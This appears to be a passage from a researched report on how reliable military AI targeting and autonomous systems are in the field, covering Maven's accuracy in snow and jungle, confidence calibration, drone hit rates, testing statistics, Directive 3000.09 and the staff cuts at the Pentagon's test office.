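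Much of the later evidence comes from people with an interest in the drone's success. The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express warned that the October claims are hard to verify independently, according to 24 Канал's *Альтернатива Starlink или маркетинговый ход* (2026) ("an alternative to Starlink or a marketing ploy"). When DW asked Helsing in April for the current hit rate, the company did not answer. If Ukraine has now flown thousands of missions, the sample is no longer too small to give a precise estimate. A hit rate of 60% over 1,000 missions would put the true rate within about three percentage points of that figure, provided that the count included aborted flights and failed launches.

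Germany planned to pay €267.7 million for 4,350 drones with simulators and other equipment, or about €61,500 per drone. At that price, each hit costs €172,000 if the drone succeeds 36% of the time and €77,000 if it succeeds 80% of the time.

### Anduril's drones also failed in tests

The American company Anduril had trouble in tests and in Ukraine. Two of its Altius drones, which can scout or carry a warhead, crashed during tests in November 2025, one of them after falling 8,000 feet (2.4 km), according to The Jerusalem Post's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. One of its Ghost X helicopter drones crashed in January 2025 during US Army training in Germany. As far as the public accounts show, these were failures of flight, not sensing.

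Anduril replied that critics had picked a few incidents out of thousands of tests a year. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* quotes the company as writing, "We do fail … a lot". The company said that engineers had found and fixed the cause of the Ghost X crash, and that soldiers then flew the drone successfully in the same exercise. This is a fair defence of testing, since a fault on a test range does less harm than one in combat. But a company can run thousands of tests and still have an unreliable drone, and Anduril did not say how many had failed.

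Anduril acknowledged that its Altius and Ghost drones struggled in Ukraine early in the war under heavy electronic warfare, when many drones hit their targets only 10–15% of the time. It gave no separate hit rate for Altius, and Ghost has none because it is a reconnaissance drone. Anduril redesigned Ghost with Ukrainian advice and says the new version, Ghost X, met new standards in Ukraine and in American jamming tests. It also says a US brigade with Ghost X performed "300 percent more effectively" in an exercise than units without it. That comparison shows the value of having a reconnaissance drone, but does not measure how often Ghost X fails under jamming.

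## Recognising military targets in snow and from new angles

Recognition software can fail even when the image is clear and nobody is jamming the sensor. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental program for recognising missiles. The program performed well in ideal conditions, but after the sensor and viewing angle changed, it was right only about 25% of the time and still assigned its answers 90% confidence.

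### A missile seen from above

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) describes an Air Force targeting program that first received data from a sensor viewing a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The program then received data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson blamed the training data.

The new angle alone could have hidden most of the features the program had learned to recognise. Suppose a missile launcher is 3 metres wide and 4 metres high, and a camera views it side-on from 30 degrees above the horizon. The launcher's side, with its wheels and doors, makes up about 70% of its visible area. From 80 degrees, the side makes up only 19%. The rest is the top, a long rectangle that could also belong to a lorry or a shipping container.

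This could have happened without any faulty images, as is typical of distribution shift, where the data a program processes in use differs from the data it was trained on. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test cannot show which change harmed performance most.

This problem is harder for armed forces to fix than for carmakers, because a carmaker can photograph pedestrians from every side, but few people can get such photographs of Russian or Chinese missiles. The viewing angle is at least easy to check, since a drone or satellite normally records where its camera was pointing. Software could therefore withhold its confidence score at angles missing from the training data. This would have exposed the problem in the Air Force test, but it would not catch a change that nobody records, such as new paint on the missiles.

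### What an operator would get wrong in 100 reports

A confidence score is calibrated if answers given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Suppose an operator receives 100 missile reports from the Air Force program, each with 90% confidence. The operator expects 10 to be wrong, but 75 are. An operator who acts on anything above 80% and checks only the rest would check none of the 100 reports.

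A program that was right just as rarely but gave its confidence as 25% would be much less dangerous, because the operator would treat its reports as leads to follow up.

Overconfidence comes partly from the way many recognition programs calculate the score. The program gives each possible label a raw score *z* for how well the image fits it, then converts the raw scores into percentages:

confidence in label *i* = exp(*z*<sub>i</sub>) / (sum of exp(*z*) over all labels)

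If the raw scores are 5 for "missile", 2.5 for "lorry" and 1 for "building", the confidence in "missile" is 91%. If an image from an unfamiliar angle fits every label worse, and the raw scores drop to 2, −0.5 and −2, the confidence is still 91%, because the formula depends only on the differences between the scores. The confidence measures how much better "missile" fits than the other labels, so an image that fits all of them badly can still get a high percentage.

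Engineers can reduce overconfidence by dividing the raw scores by a constant before the conversion. Dividing by 3 lowers the 91% to 59%. They choose the constant by comparing the program's confidence with its results on labelled test images, so the constant works only for similar images. One chosen on oblique views would probably leave the program overconfident about views from above.

An overall average can also hide the problem. Suppose the program is right 90% of the time on images from familiar angles and 25% of the time on images from overhead. If 95% of the test images come from familiar angles and 5% from overhead, it is right about 87% of the time in total, so a confidence of 90% looks nearly correct.

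### Project Maven in desert, jungle and snow

Project Maven is the US military's programme for finding objects in images from drones, satellites and other sensors. The Pentagon started it in 2017, when its drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. In Somalia, the early software labelled clouds as flying school buses, and a year later in Afghanistan it labelled trees as people, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of the early detections were wrong.

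Bloomberg published the best-known accuracy figures in 2024. York (2024) relays in *NYT* that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, with Maven's accuracy falling to 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* gives the same 84% and 60% but applies them to objects in general, and adds that Maven's training data emphasised deserts.

Snow can make a tank harder to recognise for software trained in a desert. If dark green paint reflects 10% of the light, sand 35% and snow 80%, a clean tank is 71% darker than sand and 88% darker than snow. The tank therefore stands out more in snow, but so do bushes, rocks and patches of bare earth, which the software has had little training in distinguishing from tanks. If slightly dirty snow covers the tank and reflects 75%, the tank is only 6% darker than the ground. The camera also has to shorten its exposure to keep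 bright snow from saturating the picture. It then collects less than half as much light from a clean tank as it would on sand, which makes the turret and hatches harder to distinguish.

The low winter sun also lengthens shadows. At Kyiv's latitude, a tank 2.4 metres high casts a shadow about 8 metres long at noon in late December, compared with 1.2 metres in late June. Seen from above, the winter shadow can be longer than the tank's hull.

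Other unfamiliar backgrounds have impaired recognition as much as snow has. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan managed only 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against dense jungle instead of dry, dusty ground. The software had apparently learned to rely on the dusty background when recognising people. In Ukraine, the software also did poorly on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

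### What the comparison with soldiers leaves out

The published comparison has no figure for soldiers in snow. They would probably also score below 84%, so it is unclear how much snow widened the gap between them and the software. The comparison also does not include false detections, so a program that labelled every vehicle a tank would get a perfect score for identifying tanks.

The comparison also leaves out speed. In one test on drone video, Maven detected a shepherd walking into view in less than a second, while an analyst had taken 40 seconds to notice him. The volume of images makes an even bigger difference. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images.

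If analysts have time to look at 2% of the images of an area and identify 84% of the tanks in those, they find 1.7% of all the tanks. Software that examines every image finds 60%, or 30% in snow.

The drawback is a large number of false detections. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven's deployment in Ukraine, it was still producing ten false detections for every square kilometre it assessed. In an area of 1,000 square kilometres with 100 tanks (an invented figure), it would correctly detect 60 tanks and produce 10,000 false detections, so only 0.6% of its detections would be real. Checking every detection for ten seconds would take one person 28 hours.

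That is still much faster than searching the whole area by eye. If each detection marks a square 50 metres wide, ten of them cover only 2.5% of a square kilometre. Maven was accurate enough to help people decide where to look, but far too unreliable to choose targets by itself.

### Maven's accuracy in 2025 and 2026

There appears to be no public accuracy figure for Maven from 2025 or 2026. The 60% and 30% figures are older, and the current software may be much better.

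The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's work on imagery in 2023, says the programme has helped improve its models' accuracy "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* gives no numbers for this claim and does not say whether it holds in snow or jungle. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that NGA has also set up an accreditation scheme to judge the accuracy and reliability of such models. Results from that scheme, broken down by terrain and weather, would be much more informative than a general comparison with people.

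Maven's models attach confidence scores to their detections, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*, so users would also need to know whether detections scored at 90% are correct as often in January as in July.

Officials have published more about speed. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, NGA's director judges the agency's year by how quickly its models process images and says the delay improved by 80%. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an NGA official told Manson (2026) that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000. Adding large language models raised it to 5,000. Neither measure shows how many targets the models identified correctly.

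Use of the system has still grown quickly. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, displays Maven's detections alongside other intelligence. CSIS reports that it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. By September 2026, more than 100,000 personnel were using it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

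Moving the software onto drones has been harder. In Bateman and Manson's March 2026 interview, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson said that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the autonomous drones the United States was developing. Developers had adapted Maven's algorithms from satellite images to drone cameras and supplied many pictures of Chinese ships, but the software could recognise a Chinese destroyer only sometimes. She attributed this partly to the difficulty of installing the software on many kinds of drone, so the change of viewpoint was not the only obstacle.

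Outsiders can check very little of this. Kraus notes that Project Maven has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that the number of strikes Maven has aided is classified. The investigation found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia. Civilian harm there increased after the software arrived, but that does not show the software was the cause, since the number and type of strikes can change for other reasons.

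### Retraining on local images

Retraining can quickly improve accuracy. In a 2017 trial in the Middle East, software that analysed video from a small drone initially identified objects correctly about 60% of the time. After just over a week and a handful of updates, it reached about 80%, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). But the later drop in the Philippines suggests that such gains may not carry over to another country.

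Manson told Bateman that Maven's software was not adapted to snow or to tanks when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Staff gathered new satellite images, including some of the long Russian column heading for Kyiv, and had the algorithms retrained overnight. The software then began to find targets, although Manson gave no accuracy figures from before and after the retraining.

Images of a column of tanks are convenient training examples, but they cover a narrow range of situations. Software trained mostly on them might learn that tanks stand in line on a road, and then miss one parked under trees. The training set also has to keep enough pictures of bare ground, or recognition may improve in snow but get worse in spring. *Point, click, destroy* says that a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images. Artificial images can fill some of the gaps. A known missile is fairly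 easy to draw from a new angle, but half-melted snow on a warm engine cover is harder to imitate.

Someone also has to notice that the software needs retraining. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps noticed that changing weather was degrading an algorithm and worked with its developers to improve it. Such degradation is easier to notice in an exercise, where the organisers know the position of every practice target, than in a war, where nobody has a complete list of the enemy's tanks.

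### Other kinds of image

Radar works at night and through cloud, and dry snow barely weakens its signal. A thermal camera can detect a tank's warm engine even when the tank is white, but it can't detect a cold engine. Maven already uses both types of sensor.

According to York, the 84%, 60% and 30% figures were for "various types of imaging data". If the software had several types available for each tank, combining them did not prevent the drop in snow. But the testers may have tried each type separately, and then the figures do not show what combining them would achieve. Each added sensor also needs its own labelled training images, and a new sensor may have been part of the problem in the Air Force test.

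### Human review

A reviewer can reject a false detection but never sees a tank that the software missed. If the software detects 30% of the tanks in snow and a reviewer confirms 84% of those, together they find 25% of the tanks.

Review is more useful against false detections. Suppose a reviewer of the 100 Air Force reports is right 84% of the time, whether a report is correct or wrong. The reviewer approves 21 of the 25 correct reports and 12 of the 75 wrong ones, which raises the share of correct reports from 25% to 64%. A reviewer who approves everything leaves the share at 25%. Kraus quotes an officer who said "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession.

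Careful review takes time, and the Army wants to make decisions faster. Probasco reports that about 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war. Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour. At that rate, 20 people would have 72 seconds per decision if they did nothing else and each decision needed only one person. That is little more than the Patriot crew had in 2003 before it shot down the Tornado. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's warning that the speed of the process is eroding people's ability to cross-check it.

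Reviewers also have to decide who is in a vehicle, which recognition software cannot determine. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, Shabibi writes, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

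## What tests can show about reliability in use

Excalibur met its accuracy requirement under jamming in Arizona, and the HX-2 hit its target in all 17 launches in Germany, but both did much worse at the front in Ukraine. This could happen even if the testers made no mistakes, because a test measures performance only under its own conditions. How well the result applies in use depends on who chose those conditions and how many trials they ran.

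### From demonstration to use

In a demonstration, the maker usually chooses the conditions, and its own staff operate the system. The aim is to show that the system can do the task, so one success is enough. In a developmental test, engineers check the system against its specification and look for faults to correct. They can change one condition at a time, which helps them find the cause of a failure.

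In an operational test, ordinary users work with a nearly finished system in conditions that resemble real use. POGO, an American watchdog group, considers these tests especially important because they assess whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not just whether it meets technical specifications. Once the system is in service, it builds up a record of use in conditions that testers do not control.

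| Type of evidence | Who chooses the conditions | Who operates the system | Whether an opponent reacts | Which failures count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Usually the maker | The maker's staff | Rarely | Often only those the audience sees |
| Developmental test | Engineers | Engineers or test crews | Rarely; any jamming follows a plan | Departures from the specification |
| Operational test | Testers, ideally independent of the maker | Ordinary users | Partly; a team may play the enemy | Anything that stops users from completing the task |
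| Record of use | Users, the weather and any enemy | Ordinary users | Yes, in war | Those that somebody notices and reports |

Many real events fall between these types. Records of use cover the right conditions, but their counts are often poor. Testers on a range know where every target stood, whereas a drone pilot at the front may lose the video feed before impact. Tesla could not consistently identify its own cars' crashes in poor visibility.

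### How many trials rule out a rare failure

Suppose a system has a probability *p* of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For small *p*, it is

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

After 100 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. The rule of three, which gives this figure, slightly overstates the upper bound when there are few trials. For the HX-2's 17 hits in Germany, it gives 18%, while the exact bound is 16%.

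In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to road deaths. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Automated cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph (40 km/h) would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

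A single death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two deaths raise it to about 578 million. Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. A count of *x* deaths varies by roughly √*x*, so estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. A safer car would need more miles to reach that count.

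Injuries are easier to study because they are about 70 times as common as deaths. Just under 4 million miles without a reported injury would show that a car does no worse than the human rate of 77 per 100 million miles. But engineers can't estimate a car's death rate by dividing its injury rate by 70, because a car that avoids most minor collisions but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian while driving at full speed could cause few injuries and many deaths.

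Waymo had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by June 2026, close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but it did so while carrying passengers, not in a test before release. It also changed its software and added cities during that time, while Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same, as the reliability researcher Strigini (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He was replying to Derek Jones, who had criticised the study's "simplistic assumptions".

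If every software update restarted the count, no fleet could ever complete the required miles. The 100 cars in the example would drive 1.8 million miles in a month, so with monthly updates, a month without a death would show only that the death rate was below about 166 per 100 million miles, 150 times the human rate. Restarting from zero is too strict, because a new version usually shares most of its software with the old one. Engineers have to judge how much the old miles should count, because the formula does not determine this. In a passage that Jones (2025) quotes, Strigini defended the study's conclusion for cases where accident-free driving is the only evidence of safety. Other evidence, such as tests of individual components, can shorten the time needed.

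### Weighting results by the conditions of use

A system's overall reliability is the average of its reliability in each condition, weighted by that condition's share of the trials. If a system succeeds 99% of the time in clear weather and 70% of the time in fog, its overall reliability depends on what share of the trials take place in fog.

| Share of trials in fog | Overall reliability | Failures per 1,000 trials |
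|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.7% | 13 |
| 20% | 93.2% | 68 |
| 50% | 84.5% | 155 |

If fog makes up 1% of the test but 20% of use, a system that fails far more often in fog than in clear air can fail about five times as often in use as in the test, even though the system itself is the same.

Testers can correct for this by reweighting the results, but only if they ran enough trials in fog. If 1% of a test's 1,000 runs are in fog, that is only ten runs. If seven of those succeed, the 95% interval for reliability in fog is 35% to 93%. Even if the clear-weather figure were exact, overall reliability in use could be anywhere from about 86% to 98%. With 500 runs in fog and 350 successes, the range for overall reliability narrows to about 92% to 94%. A good test therefore includes far more bad weather than the system will encounter, with results reported separately for each condition.

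Reweighting works only for conditions that the testers recorded. If they labelled every run "fog" or "clear" but did not measure visibility, their fog results may come mostly from thin fog and be of little use for estimating reliability where fog is thick.

### Why success against an opponent goes out of date

The 3/*n* rule and the weighting formula both assume that the failure rate in a given condition stays the same. This is usually reasonable for weather, because weather does not change in response to how a car performs. Last winter's results are therefore a fair guide to next winter in the same city.

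The better a weapon works, the more reason an enemy has to develop a countermeasure. The hit rate of Excalibur shells fell from over half to under a tenth within months. Suppose a weapon hits 70% of the time until the enemy finds a countermeasure and 10% of the time afterwards, and the enemy has a 30% chance of finding one in any month. After three months, the chance that the enemy still has none is 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or 34%, and the expected hit rate is 31%. Firing 1,000 test shots instead of 100 would measure the initial 70% more precisely but would not change the forecast.

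Opponents look for the conditions in which a system fails. If a recognition program fails on one camouflage pattern in 1,000, it will probably do very well in a test with random patterns. But an army that discovers the pattern can paint it on every tank, which raises the program's failure rate from 0.1% to nearly 100%.

Past success is still some evidence that a weapon will keep working, because countermeasures cost money and take time, and some of them are easy to attack. Testers can also have a team play the enemy, give it the weapon's design and let it change its methods between runs. They learn much more this way than from a test with a jammer that stays in one place at a fixed power. But a team with a few weeks on a range will probably find fewer weaknesses than an army with a year and captured weapons to study.

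### ISO 21448: hazards without a malfunction

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers road-vehicle hazards that arise without a malfunction. The standard calls for manufacturers to identify "triggering conditions", such as low sun or spray from a lorry, that can turn a sensor's limitations into a hazard. It divides driving scenarios into four groups by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer already knows about them.

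The manufacturer tests known hazardous scenarios directly, for example by driving towards a stopped car in artificial fog. It searches for unknown ones by making long drives on varied roads and running simulations with random variations. This search can never be complete. If 10,000 hours of testing reveal no new kind of hazard, the 3/*n* rule implies only that new kinds turn up less than about three times per 10,000 hours.

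ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to choose their own acceptance criteria and justify them. It does not set a fog density that every car must handle or a maximum miss rate. That is sensible for a standard that covers everything from parking aids to robotaxis, but it means that two cars can both conform and still perform very differently in fog. The standard also calls for monitoring after release. The 2022 edition still appears to be the current one.

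### Directive 3000.09: weapons against an enemy that reacts

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) governs American weapons that select or engage targets with some autonomy. It requires realistic tests that give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Its definition of failure includes the effects of jamming, spoofing and decoys, so a maker cannot excuse a miss by blaming enemy jamming.

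The directive also recognizes the tradeoff between misses and false detections. It calls for an acceptable risk of unintended attacks, which it explains need not be the lowest possible risk, since a weapon could achieve that by never firing.

Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon needs a new review if its software, its surroundings or the expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Tests must show that developers can reprogram the weapon quickly, and someone must monitor it in service for changes in its surroundings and data. As written, these rules address both distribution shift and an enemy that adapts.

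The senior review has large exceptions. It does not apply to weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, which would include drones with pixel lock. It also does not apply to supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles from sudden attacks by targeting equipment such as incoming missiles, which probably covers Patriot. The testing requirements still apply to both groups. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of policy. Changing the rules for how soldiers may use such a weapon could therefore require a review even if the weapon stays the same.

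In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make the reviews transparent. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of waivers, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, which AGORA lists as enacted. The directive sets no minimum hit rate or jamming strength, so outsiders can't easily judge how demanding a particular review was.

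In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since. The memorandum also calls for standard AI testing methods. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including "outside intended operating conditions". Including those circumstances is useful because the enemy will try to force a weapon into them.

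The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would put the review process into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Near misses are more common than disasters, so they could reveal a problem sooner if soldiers report them.

### Staff cuts at the Pentagon's test office

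DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, must judge whether the weapons it oversees have met these standards. Congress created it because of concerns that the armed services were not adequately testing their weapons, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025). Under Directive 3000.09, DOT&E also sets standards for collecting data after a weapon enters service.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, as Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) reported. POGO adds that he ended its authorisation to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise. The GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, shows what happened to the office's authorised civilian posts:

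| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Cyber assessment has recovered most of its posts, but land warfare has about a quarter of its former number. DOT&E also cut its list of programmes under oversight from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO found several reasons for this, so the staff cuts do not explain all of it. Even with the shorter list, there are now about 3.8 programmes per civilian post, up from 3.

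The armed services still run their own tests on weapons that leave the list, but those tests lose an independent check. Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might make DOT&E's second opinions worse but might not affect safety. The cuts could continue, since the Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate committee's draft bill would give DOT&E explicit responsibility for checking how autonomous weapons perform against enemies that adapt, which is hard to do well with fewer people.

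### Fielding early or testing first

Hegseth justified the cuts partly by arguing, in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), that redundant work at DOT&E was making it harder for the Pentagon to deploy the best systems quickly. He also expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

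The pressure for speed has grown since then. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command and wants it to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy", according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026).

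*Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Air Force, makes a more careful argument for early fielding. It warns that treating AI like traditional hardware would cause unnecessary delays, and recommends rapid improvement based on data and feedback from users. But it also recommends that testing continue throughout a system's life, with designers, testers and users working together much more closely, so its argument supports spreading tests out rather than doing fewer of them. It recommends caution with products whose effects are unknown, but not so much that it unduly constrains the Air Force.

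Senator Warren said the DOT&E cuts would cost service members' lives. She and Representative Donald Norcross later called the weakening of the office "dangerous", according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025).

Each side is right about different failures. When a failure depends on what the enemy does, the results of long tests lose value quickly because the enemy may have changed its methods before the tests end. Testers can then learn more from early use in small numbers than from another year on a range. But a faulty catapult, or a rule that classifies a descending friendly aircraft as a missile, does not depend on the enemy's latest countermeasure. Testers can find such faults in peacetime, and delaying use to test for them does not make the results outdated.

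How much harm a failure does also matters. A drone that misses its target usually just wastes money, while an air-defence system that misclassifies a friendly aircraft can kill its crew. Suppose a system has a fault that causes a fatal error once in every 1,000 engagements on average. A test of 300 engagements has only a 26% chance of revealing it. If the army then uses the system in 10,000 engagements, it can expect about ten fatal errors. If it stops using the system after the first error, investigates, and fixes the fault before using it again, there may be only one.

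Early fielding depends on someone noticing failures and having the authority to stop using the system. It makes little sense to justify early fielding by what the army will learn in use while cutting the office that sets standards for data collection. Fuller testing has a similar weakness, because the faults it finds may not be fixed. Exercises had shown Patriot's misclassifications before 2003, but the Army still went to war without fixing the problem.

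Automated cars usually face no enemy, so their test results stay valid longer and there is less reason to rush their release. Early release can still save lives if the cars already crash less often than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock recommend regulations that can change as the technology develops, because no feasible amount of test driving can show before release whether the cars are safer. Regulators could, for example, allow driverless cars in clear weather first and in fog only after separate tests.

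### Simulation and fault injection

Simulation can greatly reduce the distance cars have to drive in tests, because it can skip the uneventful miles. Suppose a car meets a stopped vehicle in thick fog once in 100,000 miles, and engineers want to show that it hits one no more than once in 100 million miles. On real roads, this would take about 300 million miles without a collision. In simulation, they only have to show that the car hits the vehicle in no more than one encounter in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 simulated encounters without a collision.

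The saving holds only if the engineers know how often such encounters happen, which they can learn only from real roads, and if the simulated fog affects the sensors as real fog does. If the simulator leaves out water on the lens, and the car really fails in one encounter in 100, the true collision rate is at least ten times the target. Another million simulated encounters would not reveal this, because more runs reduce random error but not errors in the simulator.

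Engineers can check the simulator by repeating some of its encounters on a test track. If the car completes 300 track runs without a collision, its failure rate is probably below 1%. That many runs would be enough to reveal a badly wrong simulator, but too few to confirm a failure rate of one in 1,000.

Fault injection adds failures, such as a frozen camera image or a false position, to a simulated or real system. It is especially useful for testing degradation detection, because the engineers know exactly when the fault began and can measure how long the warning took. They can also repeat the same drive with and without the fault. But they can inject only faults they have thought of, and a fault's effect in a test does not show how often that fault happens in use.

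Testing only a few levels of each fault may also miss failures at the levels in between. Recognition software is less predictable than a bridge, which will almost certainly hold 20 tonnes if it holds 10 and 40. The National Academies note that many AI models fail in brittle and unintuitive ways when their data is corrupted, and that theory does not explain this well. A program that recognises a tank under light snow and heavy snow may therefore miss it under patchy snow.

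Engineers can use fault injection to test guided weapons by cutting off satellite navigation at different points in a simulated flight and recording how far the weapon misses. The results remain useful when the jammer changes, because the enemy can move where the jamming begins but cannot alter how quickly the weapon drifts without a signal. An army that learns where the jamming now starts can use these results to estimate the new miss distance without repeating the whole test.
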